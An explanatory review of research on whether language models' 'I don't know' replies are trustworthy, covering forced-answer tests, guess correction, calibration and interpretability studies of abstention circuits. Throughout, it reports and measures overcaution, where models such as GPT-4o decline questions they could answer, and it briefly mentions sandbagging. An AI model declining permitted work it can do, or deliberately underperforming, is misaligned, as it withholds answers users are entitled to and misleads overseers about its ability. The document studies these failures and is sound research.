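# Can a language model's own statement that it doesn't know be trusted?

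## What does "I don't know" claim, and what would make it trustworthy?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens already written:

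P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Developers first fit a model to a large body of text, then train it further on example conversations and on judgements of its replies, until it behaves as an assistant. The model produces "I don't know" the same way it produces any other reply. It generates those tokens when the text so far makes them probable, which may happen because the model has no answer or for a different reason.

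Researchers call a reply that declines to answer an abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats it as a matter of degree, because a model can write that it is unable to answer and then offer a guess anyway. The survey lists five kinds of wording for abstentions, and only one mentions a lack of knowledge or certainty. In the other four, the model replies that it cannot assist, disputes the question, gives several views without choosing one, or answers cautiously with a warning about risk.

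### Four things the reply can mean

The plainest meaning of "I don't know" is that the model lacks the answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a typical example, the question of which American television station first carried the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Few documents record the answer, so a model may never have learned it.

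An abstention can also mean that the question has no answer, or no single one. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example of asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out. More than one film has that title, and adding "2006" removes the ambiguity. An abstention can also mean that the model has an answer but will not give it, as when a user asks how to pick a front door lock. Safety training causes most such refusals. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, would be a more troubling cause.

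These meanings correspond roughly to the three causes of abstention in Wen and colleagues' survey: the model's knowledge, the query, and human values. Itai and colleagues looked for all three inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each cause, they compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on prompts that call for abstention and on near-identical prompts that do not. The three average differences pointed in mostly separate directions, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. The causes are harder to separate in practice, though. To represent missing knowledge, the researchers asked about invented things, such as the author of a novel called *Starlight Reverie*. Nobody could answer a question about a novel that does not exist, so the cause could also be the query.

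The fourth meaning, which falls outside that scheme, is that the model may be imitating a cautious style. Its training text contains many people, and by now many AI systems, professing uncertainty in certain kinds of situations. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that "I am uncertain" may only reproduce those patterns. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a third option, "Unknown", to true-or-false logic problems, and models often chose it. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", the models chose that almost as often, and one explained that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. This does not by itself prove that the uncertainty was fake, since an uncertain model might choose any option that let it avoid answering true or false, but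 it does show that the way the options are set up can lead a model to abstain even when none of them mentions not knowing.

Some tests don't distinguish between these meanings. For *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with a single option reading "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of them, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which made this option correct. A model can pick it either because it doesn't know the answer or because it knows the answer and sees that it isn't listed.

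### Accuracy and grounding

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets conditions for taking a model's report about itself seriously, two of which matter most here. The report must be accurate, but Lindsey notes that models sometimes claim to lack knowledge they have. It must also be grounded, meaning that the report would change if the internal state were different. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise requires a causal connection between the state and the report.

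A report can be accurate without being grounded. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training included that description. Similarly, a model that knows nothing about South Indian classical music could be trained to decline every question about it, and all its abstentions would be true. If its developers then taught it the subject without changing that habit, it would go on declining, and the abstentions would be false.

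Researchers disagree about how much grounding present models have. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Song and colleagues in which models predicted their own judgements of grammar no better than a different model with equivalent knowledge could. It concludes that most apparent self-knowledge is narration learned from text. Lindsey altered models' activations directly and found that their reports sometimes changed to match, but unreliably. The best models detected and named an implanted concept about 20% of the time. A user deciding whether to look elsewhere for an answer needs only accuracy, but grounding affects whether that accuracy will last when the model, topic or wording changes.

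### What it is for a model to know a fact

To call an abstention true or false, we have to decide what the model knows. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five of their definitions to language models. One equates knowledge with true belief, provided the believer also accepts what follows from it. To count as knowing that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, a model should also be able to say where he lives. Another adds the requirement that the belief be justified. Both exclude lucky guesses. Researchers commonly use a much looser test. They show the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and credit it with knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may answer Berlin there but Hamburg when the sentence is reworded.

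Three working definitions are in use, and each comes with a procedure.

- *The model answers correctly when it has to answer.* One question, with no option to decline, settles the matter.
- *It answers correctly across different versions of the question.* Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask about each fact in four ways, two running from subject to object and two in reverse, and sample eight responses to each. The model knows the fact only if more than half of its gradable responses are right on all four.
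- *The fact can be read from its activations.* Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to predict whether a proposed answer is right. They then measure knowledge as the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which the right answer gets the higher score.

Suppose a model declines to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. If the model gives that name when pressed, its abstention was false under the first definition. But if the same model can't say where Oasis first played, it didn't know the fact under the second definition, so its abstention was true. Another model may get the name wrong even when pressed, while a probe ranks "Oasis" above every other candidate. Under the third definition, that model knew the answer, so its abstention was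 false.

Such disagreements are common. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the text that preceded it in the source. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts, but by the strict four-question standard they fail to recall 26–34% directly. Recall depended significantly on the rarity of the fact and the direction of the question, but not on the question's wording. Models that could not produce the answer to a reversed question could often still pick it from a list.

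Gekhman and colleagues tested three smaller models on about 1,700 questions. The probes found 40% more knowledge, on average, than the best measure based on the models' output probabilities, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But the researchers had to supply the true answer before the probe could rank it, so this result shows recognition, which doesn't help a user who asks an open question. The answer a model gives when forced to respond is a better standard for deciding whether the user lost something when the model abstained. The usual notion of a false abstention relies on this standard, since it means that the model declined a question it could have answered correctly.

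### Asking again without the option to decline

The forced-answer test applies this standard directly. The researcher collects the questions a model declined, asks them again without allowing it to decline, and counts the right answers. Some of those will be lucky guesses, so the raw count needs a correction.

Let *k* be the share of the declined questions to which the model really has the answer, and *g* the chance that a guess is right. If the model always answers correctly when it knows and guesses blindly when it does not, its accuracy *a* on the second attempt will be

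a = k + (1 − k)g.

Subtracting *g* from both sides gives a − g = k(1 − g), and therefore

k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

*Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for five-option questions in medical examinations, where *g* is 1/5. The old examiners' rule of deducting a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer is also based on this equation.

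When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems their models had declined, the models got about 66% right. The chance of guessing a true-or-false problem correctly, *g*, is 0.5, so k = (0.66 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.32. About a third of the abstentions were therefore false, because the models could solve those problems. They could not solve the other 68%, but would have guessed about half of them correctly.

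The derivation assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, and *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* reports that critics have attacked this assumption in examinations since the 1920s. A test-taker who can always rule out three of five options, and guesses between the other two, scores 50%. The formula then gives k = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375, even though the test-taker knows none of the answers. Firm misconceptions bias the estimate downward, because they produce more wrong answers than chance would. Open questions with a hard-to-guess answer, such as a person's spouse or a singer's record label, largely avoid the problem because *g* is close to zero, so *k* is close to *a*.

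The second attempt must also be identical to the first except for the option to decline. Calderon and colleagues found that when reasoning models were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. If only the second attempt allows this reasoning, the test credits the model with answers it could not have given on the first.

Researchers who study people faced the same difficulty earlier. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* describes the worry that a "don't know" box hides partial knowledge. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007) tested this by requiring respondents who had chosen "don't know" to give their best guess, and they did no better than chance. Their *k*, the share of decliners who know the answer, was about zero, compared with 0.32 for the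 models on logic problems. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know". That 3% is a share of the people who know the fact, not of those who decline, so it can differ greatly from *k*.

### Counting true and false abstentions

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, all with definite answers. It knows the answers to 600 and declines 10% of those questions, which makes 60 false abstentions. Of the 400 questions whose answers it doesn't know, it declines 60%, or 240, and gets the other 160 wrong. So 240 of its 300 abstentions, or 80%, are true.

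Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 540 right. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. Its accuracy is about 77% on the questions it answers and 54% over all questions. Researchers usually report coverage and accuracy together, because a model can have perfect accuracy on the questions it answers by declining to answer nearly all the questions it is given.

Published rates of false abstention can count true statements of "I don't know" as errors. The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey counts an abstention as false whenever human annotators have labelled the question as one that should be answered. If they apply that label to any question with a definite answer, all 300 abstentions in the example count as errors. The false abstention rate is then 30% and no abstentions count as correct, even though a forced-answer test would show that four in five were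 true.

Declining is all-or-nothing, but a system can also attach a confidence to each answer and decline when it falls below some threshold. That confidence can come from the model's words, its token probabilities or the agreement among repeated samples. It is calibrated if 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

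Calibration alone is of little use for deciding when to abstain. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated system with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting the errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 questions, the system would withhold about 39 right answers and 20 to 23 wrong ones, so nearly two in three of the answers it withheld would be right.

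### The same habit in a more knowledgeable model

Now let the model in the example learn more, until it knows 900 of the 1,000 answers, and keep its habits as they were.

| | Knows 600 | Knows 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Known, answered | 540 | 810 |
| Known, declined (false abstentions) | 60 | 90 |
| Not known, answered wrongly | 160 | 40 |
| Not known, declined (true abstentions) | 240 | 60 |
| Coverage | 70% | 85% |
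| Accuracy on answered questions | 77% | 95% |
| Share of abstentions that are true | 80% | 40% |
| AUROC of the choice to answer or decline | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second model is better on every ordinary measure, but most of its abstentions are false. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares known with unknown questions regardless of how many there are of each.

Bayes' rule explains the fall. Both models decline 60% of unknown questions and 10% of known ones, so an abstention multiplies the odds that the model lacks the answer by six. For the first model, those odds rise from 400:600 to 4:1. For the second, they rise from 100:900 to only 2:3. The second model's abstention is still informative, since it raises the chance that the model lacks the answer from 10% to 40%, but the model is still more likely to have the answer than to lack it. To bring the share of true abstentions back to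 80% while still declining 60% of unknown questions, the second model could decline only 15 of its 900 known questions, instead of 90.

The starting odds depend in turn on what counts as knowing. Suppose a frontier model abstained at these same rates on Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts. If knowing a fact means being able to recall it directly, the model doesn't know about 30% of them, and 72% of its abstentions would be true. If knowing means only that the fact is encoded, it doesn't know 4%, and 20% of its abstentions would be true.

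## What happens inside a model when it declines to answer?

The worked example above assumed that a model declines 60% of the questions it can't answer and 10% of those it can. Two lines of research try to explain such rates. One treats declining as a decision rule, in which the model declines when its confidence in its best answer is too low. The other looks inside the network for the components that make it more likely to answer or to decline.

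### Confidence, then a threshold

The decision rule comes from psychology, where researchers use it to explain how people and animals decide whether to commit to a choice. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it also describes language models. In the first stage, the model processes the question and arrives at an answer with some confidence *C*, between 0 and 1. In the second, *C* meets a threshold *T*. The comparison is gradual, so the chance of declining is

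P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/τ)).

When *C* equals *T*, the model declines half the time. τ sets how sharply the model switches from declining to answering. If τ is tiny, the model declines almost everything below the threshold and answers almost everything above it.

To test this, the researchers needed a measure of confidence that the option to decline couldn't influence. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult, short factual questions, and gave each four possible answers. In the first round, the models had to choose one. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions to get a log-probability confidence. In the second round, they asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining.

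GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to choose an answer. When it could decline as a fifth option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor the researchers tested, such as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it.

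The fitted threshold was about 77%, and τ was about 20 percentage points. With these values, the formula implies that GPT-4o would decline 79% of questions on which it was 50% confident, but also 34% of those on which it was 90% confident.

The 77% is a rough figure because it depends on which predictors the fit includes. It comes from a fit that also accounts for question difficulty, while the coefficients of the fit that uses confidence alone put the halfway point at about 56%. Confidence also leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. On a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scores 0.11 and all the predictors together score 0.14.

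The prompt matters too. The second-round prompt included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", an instruction to choose option 5 if the model saw no clearly correct answer, and a reminder that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a right option, but a model could choose option 5 because it took the warning seriously and none of the names looked right. Madhusudhan and colleagues' combined "I Don't Know/None of the above" option has the same ambiguity.

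Other models responded very differently to the same words. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model declined 82% of the questions, and Google's Gemma 3 27B declined 27%. The fitted confidence thresholds were about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma, so at 50% confidence DeepSeek would usually decline and Gemma would usually answer. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4%, which was too few to analyse.

### What the threshold cost

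Because both rounds used the same questions, the first can serve as a forced-answer test for the second. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o got 637 right when forced to answer and 300 right when free to decline. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, the missing 337 right answers all belong to the 566 questions it declined. It had therefore got about 60% of those questions right in the first round. A blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so the guess correction gives

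k = (0.595 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.46.

By this estimate, GPT-4o had the answer to nearly half the questions it declined. The same calculation works for the other three models.

| Per 1,000 questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when forced to answer | 637 | 677 | 658 | 551 |
| Right when free to decline | 300 | 138 | 401 | 416 |
| Declined | 566 | 820 | 438 | 272 |
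| Declined, but right when forced | 337 | 539 | 257 | 135 |
| The same as a share of those declined | 60% | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| After guess correction at 25% | 46% | 54% | 45% | 33% |

These corrected figures are probably too high, because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Each question had one unrelated decoy like Golden Gate, and when GPT-4o made a mistake, it chose that decoy least often. If it could always exclude one option, a guess would succeed a third of the time and *k* would fall to 39%, or to 19% if it could always exclude two.

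The subtraction also assumes that the answers stayed the same between rounds. In 82% of cases, GPT-4o's first-round choice was still its preferred real option in the second. Only changes on the questions it answered affect the result, and Kumaran and colleagues found that preferences were more stable on those questions than on those the models declined. A net change of 20 answers from right to wrong, or the reverse, would move the 46% figure by about five percentage points.

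Under the same assumption, GPT-4o gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. It declined 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, so its choices had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's log-probability confidence, so either the model didn't use most of that signal when deciding whether to answer, or some of its answers changed between the rounds.

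### Changing the confidence, changing the threshold

The evidence so far is only a correlation. To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to inspection. They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it had strongly favored its answer over declining and 25 on which it had only slightly favored it. They subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction, then added this direction to or subtracted it from Gemma's activations on 500 new questions. The change was at most 6% of the activations' usual size.

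Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Between those two settings, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma answered about 60 more of every 100 questions at the high-confidence setting than at the low-confidence one, and about 30 of those extra answers were right. That is 51%, or 34% after correcting for guessing, which is close to the 33% in the table, although the two figures come from different experiments.

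Steering might have worked by changing either Gemma's confidence or how much confidence it needed before answering. The researchers separated these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect comes through each possible mechanism. They attributed 67% of the effect to probability shifting from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

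These results are weaker evidence for a separate confidence signal than they appear to be. The researchers built the steering direction from the gap between answering and declining, so it may contain a direct push towards or away from option 5. The route that received 67% is also a shift of probability away from option 5, which is almost the same as choosing option 5 less often. The experiment shows that a small change in the middle of the network can control abstention, but not that the change affects confidence alone. The correlation with first-round confidence doesn't have this problem, since the models had no option 5 when the researchers measured that confidence.

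The threshold is easier to change, because a prompt can state one. In another round, the researchers told the models to estimate silently how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer only if the estimate exceeded a given percentage, which varied from 0 to 100. GPT-4o declined more as the stated threshold rose, and its confidence from the first round still predicted which questions it declined. The threshold and the confidence had about equal effects on whether it declined.

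GPT-4o did not follow the stated number exactly, though. The fitted rule for its halfway point was

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6,

with both quantities in percentage points. At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would be undecided at 80% confidence only when the stated threshold was also 80%. GPT-4o was already undecided at 46%, so it declined many questions that the instruction told it to answer. DeepSeek came much closer, with a halfway point of about 76%. Gemma hardly declined at all with the original wording until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases, and they used the one that produced the most abstentions when the threshold was 100%.

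Verbal confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models beyond what log-probability confidence could predict alone, although it was a poorer guide to whether their answers were right.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

The two-stage rule describes what a model does but not which parts of the network do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024. They approximated the model with a simpler one made of features, which are patterns of activation that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features activated or suppressed which others on a given prompt, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening the features in the original model.

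When the researchers gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, outside the chat format, it completed the sentence with pickleball. When a user asked the same question in a chat, Haiku produced an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so declining appears to be the default response to any question from a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

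If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features on the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

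In one test, activating the unfamiliar-name features failed to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The researchers usually had to push features far beyond their ordinary strength to get interesting effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They chose their examples from the cases that worked, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

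*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Google's Gemma 2 models, provides more systematic evidence. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost exclusively on one group. The best features separated known from unknown names across all four categories. A known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while an unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

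Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline nearly every question in a set of 100 about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstention. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. These interventions were about twice the usual size of the activations, much larger than Kumaran and colleagues', and changes that large may have effects that never occur in normal use.

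The features came from the base version of Gemma, before its developers had trained it to chat or to decline questions. It seems that the base model had already learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chat training then connected this distinction to declining.

The unknown-name feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma, certain attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another, carry facts from the name to the point where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for known names. If a name wrongly activates the feature, the model might therefore be both more likely to decline and less able to find the answer. If so, a forced-answer test would miss some knowledge, because removing the option to decline wouldn't restore attention to the name.

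The two-stage rule can't be fully explained by treating familiarity with a name as its confidence and the default refusal as its threshold. Kumaran and colleagues found almost no trace of Gemma's later confidence in its activations at the end of the question, when the model had already read the name but had not yet seen the options. Its confidence must have depended largely on comparing the possible answers, which is impossible for an open question like the one about Michael Batkin.

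### When familiarity misleads

A model can recognise a name but lack the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some known-answer features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

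Haiku declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and the known-answer features stayed inactive. When the researchers activated them, the model made up an answer. This is a rough forced-answer test, and it suggests that the model didn't know the answer when it declined.

The opposite error would produce a false abstention, in which the model has the fact but declines to answer because the name doesn't register as familiar enough. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a possible example in Gemma-4-12B, which declined to identify 7 of 42 well-known Polish athletes. A measure of familiarity taken from the model's activations was generally lower for these seven than for the other 35, and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.955.

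That doesn't prove the seven abstentions were false. The athletes were well known in Poland, but Gemma may have had little information about them. In a larger set of Polish people and places, only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, even for the most popular tenth of the names.

The mechanism suggests where to look for false abstentions. Since "Michael Joordan" activates Gemma's unknown-name feature, a misspelled name could make a model decline a question it could otherwise answer. The same may happen with questions that give an obscure detail and ask for a famous name. For example, the question "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" names an unfamiliar venue, while the familiar name, Oasis, appears only in the answer. This second case is harder to test because Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts in reverse, so a model that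 declines such a question may be unable to produce the answer.

### What newer experiments found

Brzezinka also repeated the steering test, with a clearer result than the original. Adding or subtracting a single familiarity direction at one layer of Gemma-4-12B raised abstention on well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered it on unknown names from 73% to 0%. The effect grew steadily with the amount added or subtracted. But among the unknown and invented names, activations in later layers predicted which ones the model declined, while familiarity didn't. This fits the idea that one part of the network detects whether a name is familiar and another part turns that into a reply.

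A model can have the familiarity signal without using it to decline. In an earlier study by Brzezinka, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the activations of the Polish Bielik language models separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet out of 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom didn't exist, the models declined twice and hedged once. They wrote fluent biographies for the rest. Counting abstentions would therefore understate how well these models can tell real athletes from invented ones, because they lack the habit of declining.

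*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that appears to conflict with the original study. Working with the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the researchers could also separate real names from invented ones perfectly. But when they amplified a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times, the model declined no more often. Adding the direction that best separated the two groups of activations made it invent more answers. The directions for detecting an invented name and for declining were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four small models.

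The choice of feature may explain the disagreement. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature from layer 22 of 26, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found their best features in the middle layers, where a change can still affect how the model retrieves facts. The angle between the two directions does little to settle the disagreement, since Galeone and colleagues found that it doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. They also partly connected the two directions by tilting the detection direction 15 degrees towards the direction for declining. This made Gemma decline 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible-sounding ones, while it wrongly declined fewer than 2% of questions about real things.

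Changing how often a model declines for one reason can also affect how often it declines for others. Itai and colleagues concluded that their three directions in Qwen3-4B, for missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests, share a common component. When they steered the model with one of these directions, its abstentions in the other two cases also changed. The steering also made it decline questions it should have answered. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests could therefore make it decline more factual questions, though this experiment changed activations and didn't test training.

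The idea that models decline by default faces a more basic challenge from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. For each question, they compared the model's score for the likeliest first token of an answer with its score for the likeliest first token of an abstention:

Δ = (score of best answering token) − (score of best declining token).

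A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ before the model wrote anything matched whether it went on to answer or decline. At least in these models, the decision is almost always settled before the first word, so any explanation that follows an "I don't know" comes after the decision.

Δ can be written as a sum of contributions from the network's components, plus a remainder. To find which components mattered, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Typically, about 5% of the components had a clear role. Those that favoured answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that favoured declining, which were often too weak to reverse the push towards answering that had already built up. This is nearly the reverse of what happens in Haiku, which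 declines unless something familiar stops it.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a commercial model handled questions about particular people. Nguyen and colleagues studied how smaller open models handled questions that had no definite answer or came with a passage that left the answer out. A model may handle an unfamiliar name differently from a passage with missing information.

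Their experiment also shows that the components hold more information than the model's choice reflects. If the models followed the sign of Δ, they would decline 32% of the answerable questions. The researchers trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the important components, and it declined only 12.7% and made more correct decisions overall. A question counts as answerable even if the model would get it wrong, so some of the 32% may have been questions the model could not have answered correctly. Still, the classifier used only signals already present in the model, so many of these abstentions did not come from a lack of information about whether the question could be answered.

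## How often does a model decline a question it could have answered?

The estimate that GPT-4o could have answered nearly half the questions it declined comes from one prompt and one set of questions. Other experiments found shares from about one in twenty to two in three, and the result depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false problems

Ling and colleagues gave three low-cost commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with some facts and a conclusion to judge. Half came from FLD, a computer-generated collection of nonsense sentences in which a proof can take up to 20 steps. The rest came from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. The models got 79.4% right when they could choose only "True" or "False". When the researchers added "Unknown", accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models chose the new option for 34.5% of the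 problems, although it was never correct.

The option's label and position made little difference. "I don't know" and "Indeterminate" worked as well as "Unknown", and replacing "Unknown" with a random word ("Cerulean" or "Triangular") changed the abstention rate by only 2.5 points on average. Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option with any label is enough to trigger abstention, and that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining.

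The prompt, however, gave the random word a meaning. When the researchers added the third option to the FLD problems, they also changed the instruction to ask whether the conclusion was true, false "or undetermined". They kept that instruction when they replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean", so a model that judged the conclusion undetermined could only pick "Cerulean". To show that the extra option has an effect by itself, the researchers would have had to add "Cerulean" without changing the original instruction.

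### How many of the declined problems could the models solve?

Some of the correct answers lost in the 19.8-point fall in accuracy were lucky guesses. If a model starts declining problems it used to guess on, its accuracy drops even though it has withheld nothing it knew. Applying the guess correction to the accuracy without "Unknown" gives an estimate of how many problems each model could solve without guessing.

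| | Right without "Unknown" | Solvable, after guess correction | Right with "Unknown" | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 57% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 24% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 53% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
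| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

In every row, accuracy with "Unknown" available is within four points of the share of problems the model could solve. GPT-5.4-nano could solve about 24% of the FLD problems. With "Unknown" available, it got 23.2% right and 7.4% wrong, and declined the rest. Ling and colleagues call this result the clearest case against genuine uncertainty because the model declined more problems than it had previously got right, but a model that knew exactly which problems it could solve would have scored almost the same.

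The matching totals don't prove that the models declined the right problems. Across all six rows, the models lost 19.8 right answers for every 34.5 problems they declined, so they had previously got about 57% of the declined problems right. After the guess correction, k = (0.57 − 0.5)/0.5, or roughly 15%. The rows taken separately give between 10% and 20%. These figures assume that accuracy on the remaining problems stayed the same. A net change of up to two points either way would put the overall estimate between 3% and 26%.

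Ling and colleagues' own forced-answer test gave a figure about twice as high, 32%. They ran it in the same conversation, with the model's first attempt still visible. They told the model that the problem could be reasoned out and that it should pay more attention and overcome the limits of its ability. The model therefore got a second attempt and some encouragement, as well as losing the option to decline. They describe the 32% as a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that were false, but it may include problems that the models could solve only on a second try.

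Accuracy on the declined problems in this test also varied widely, from 52.5% to 83.4% depending on the model and the collection, which corresponds to a *k* between 5% and 67%. GPT-5.4-nano on FLD had the lowest accuracy and accounted for about a third of all abstentions. Nearly all of those abstentions were true, meaning the model couldn't solve the problem even when pressed.

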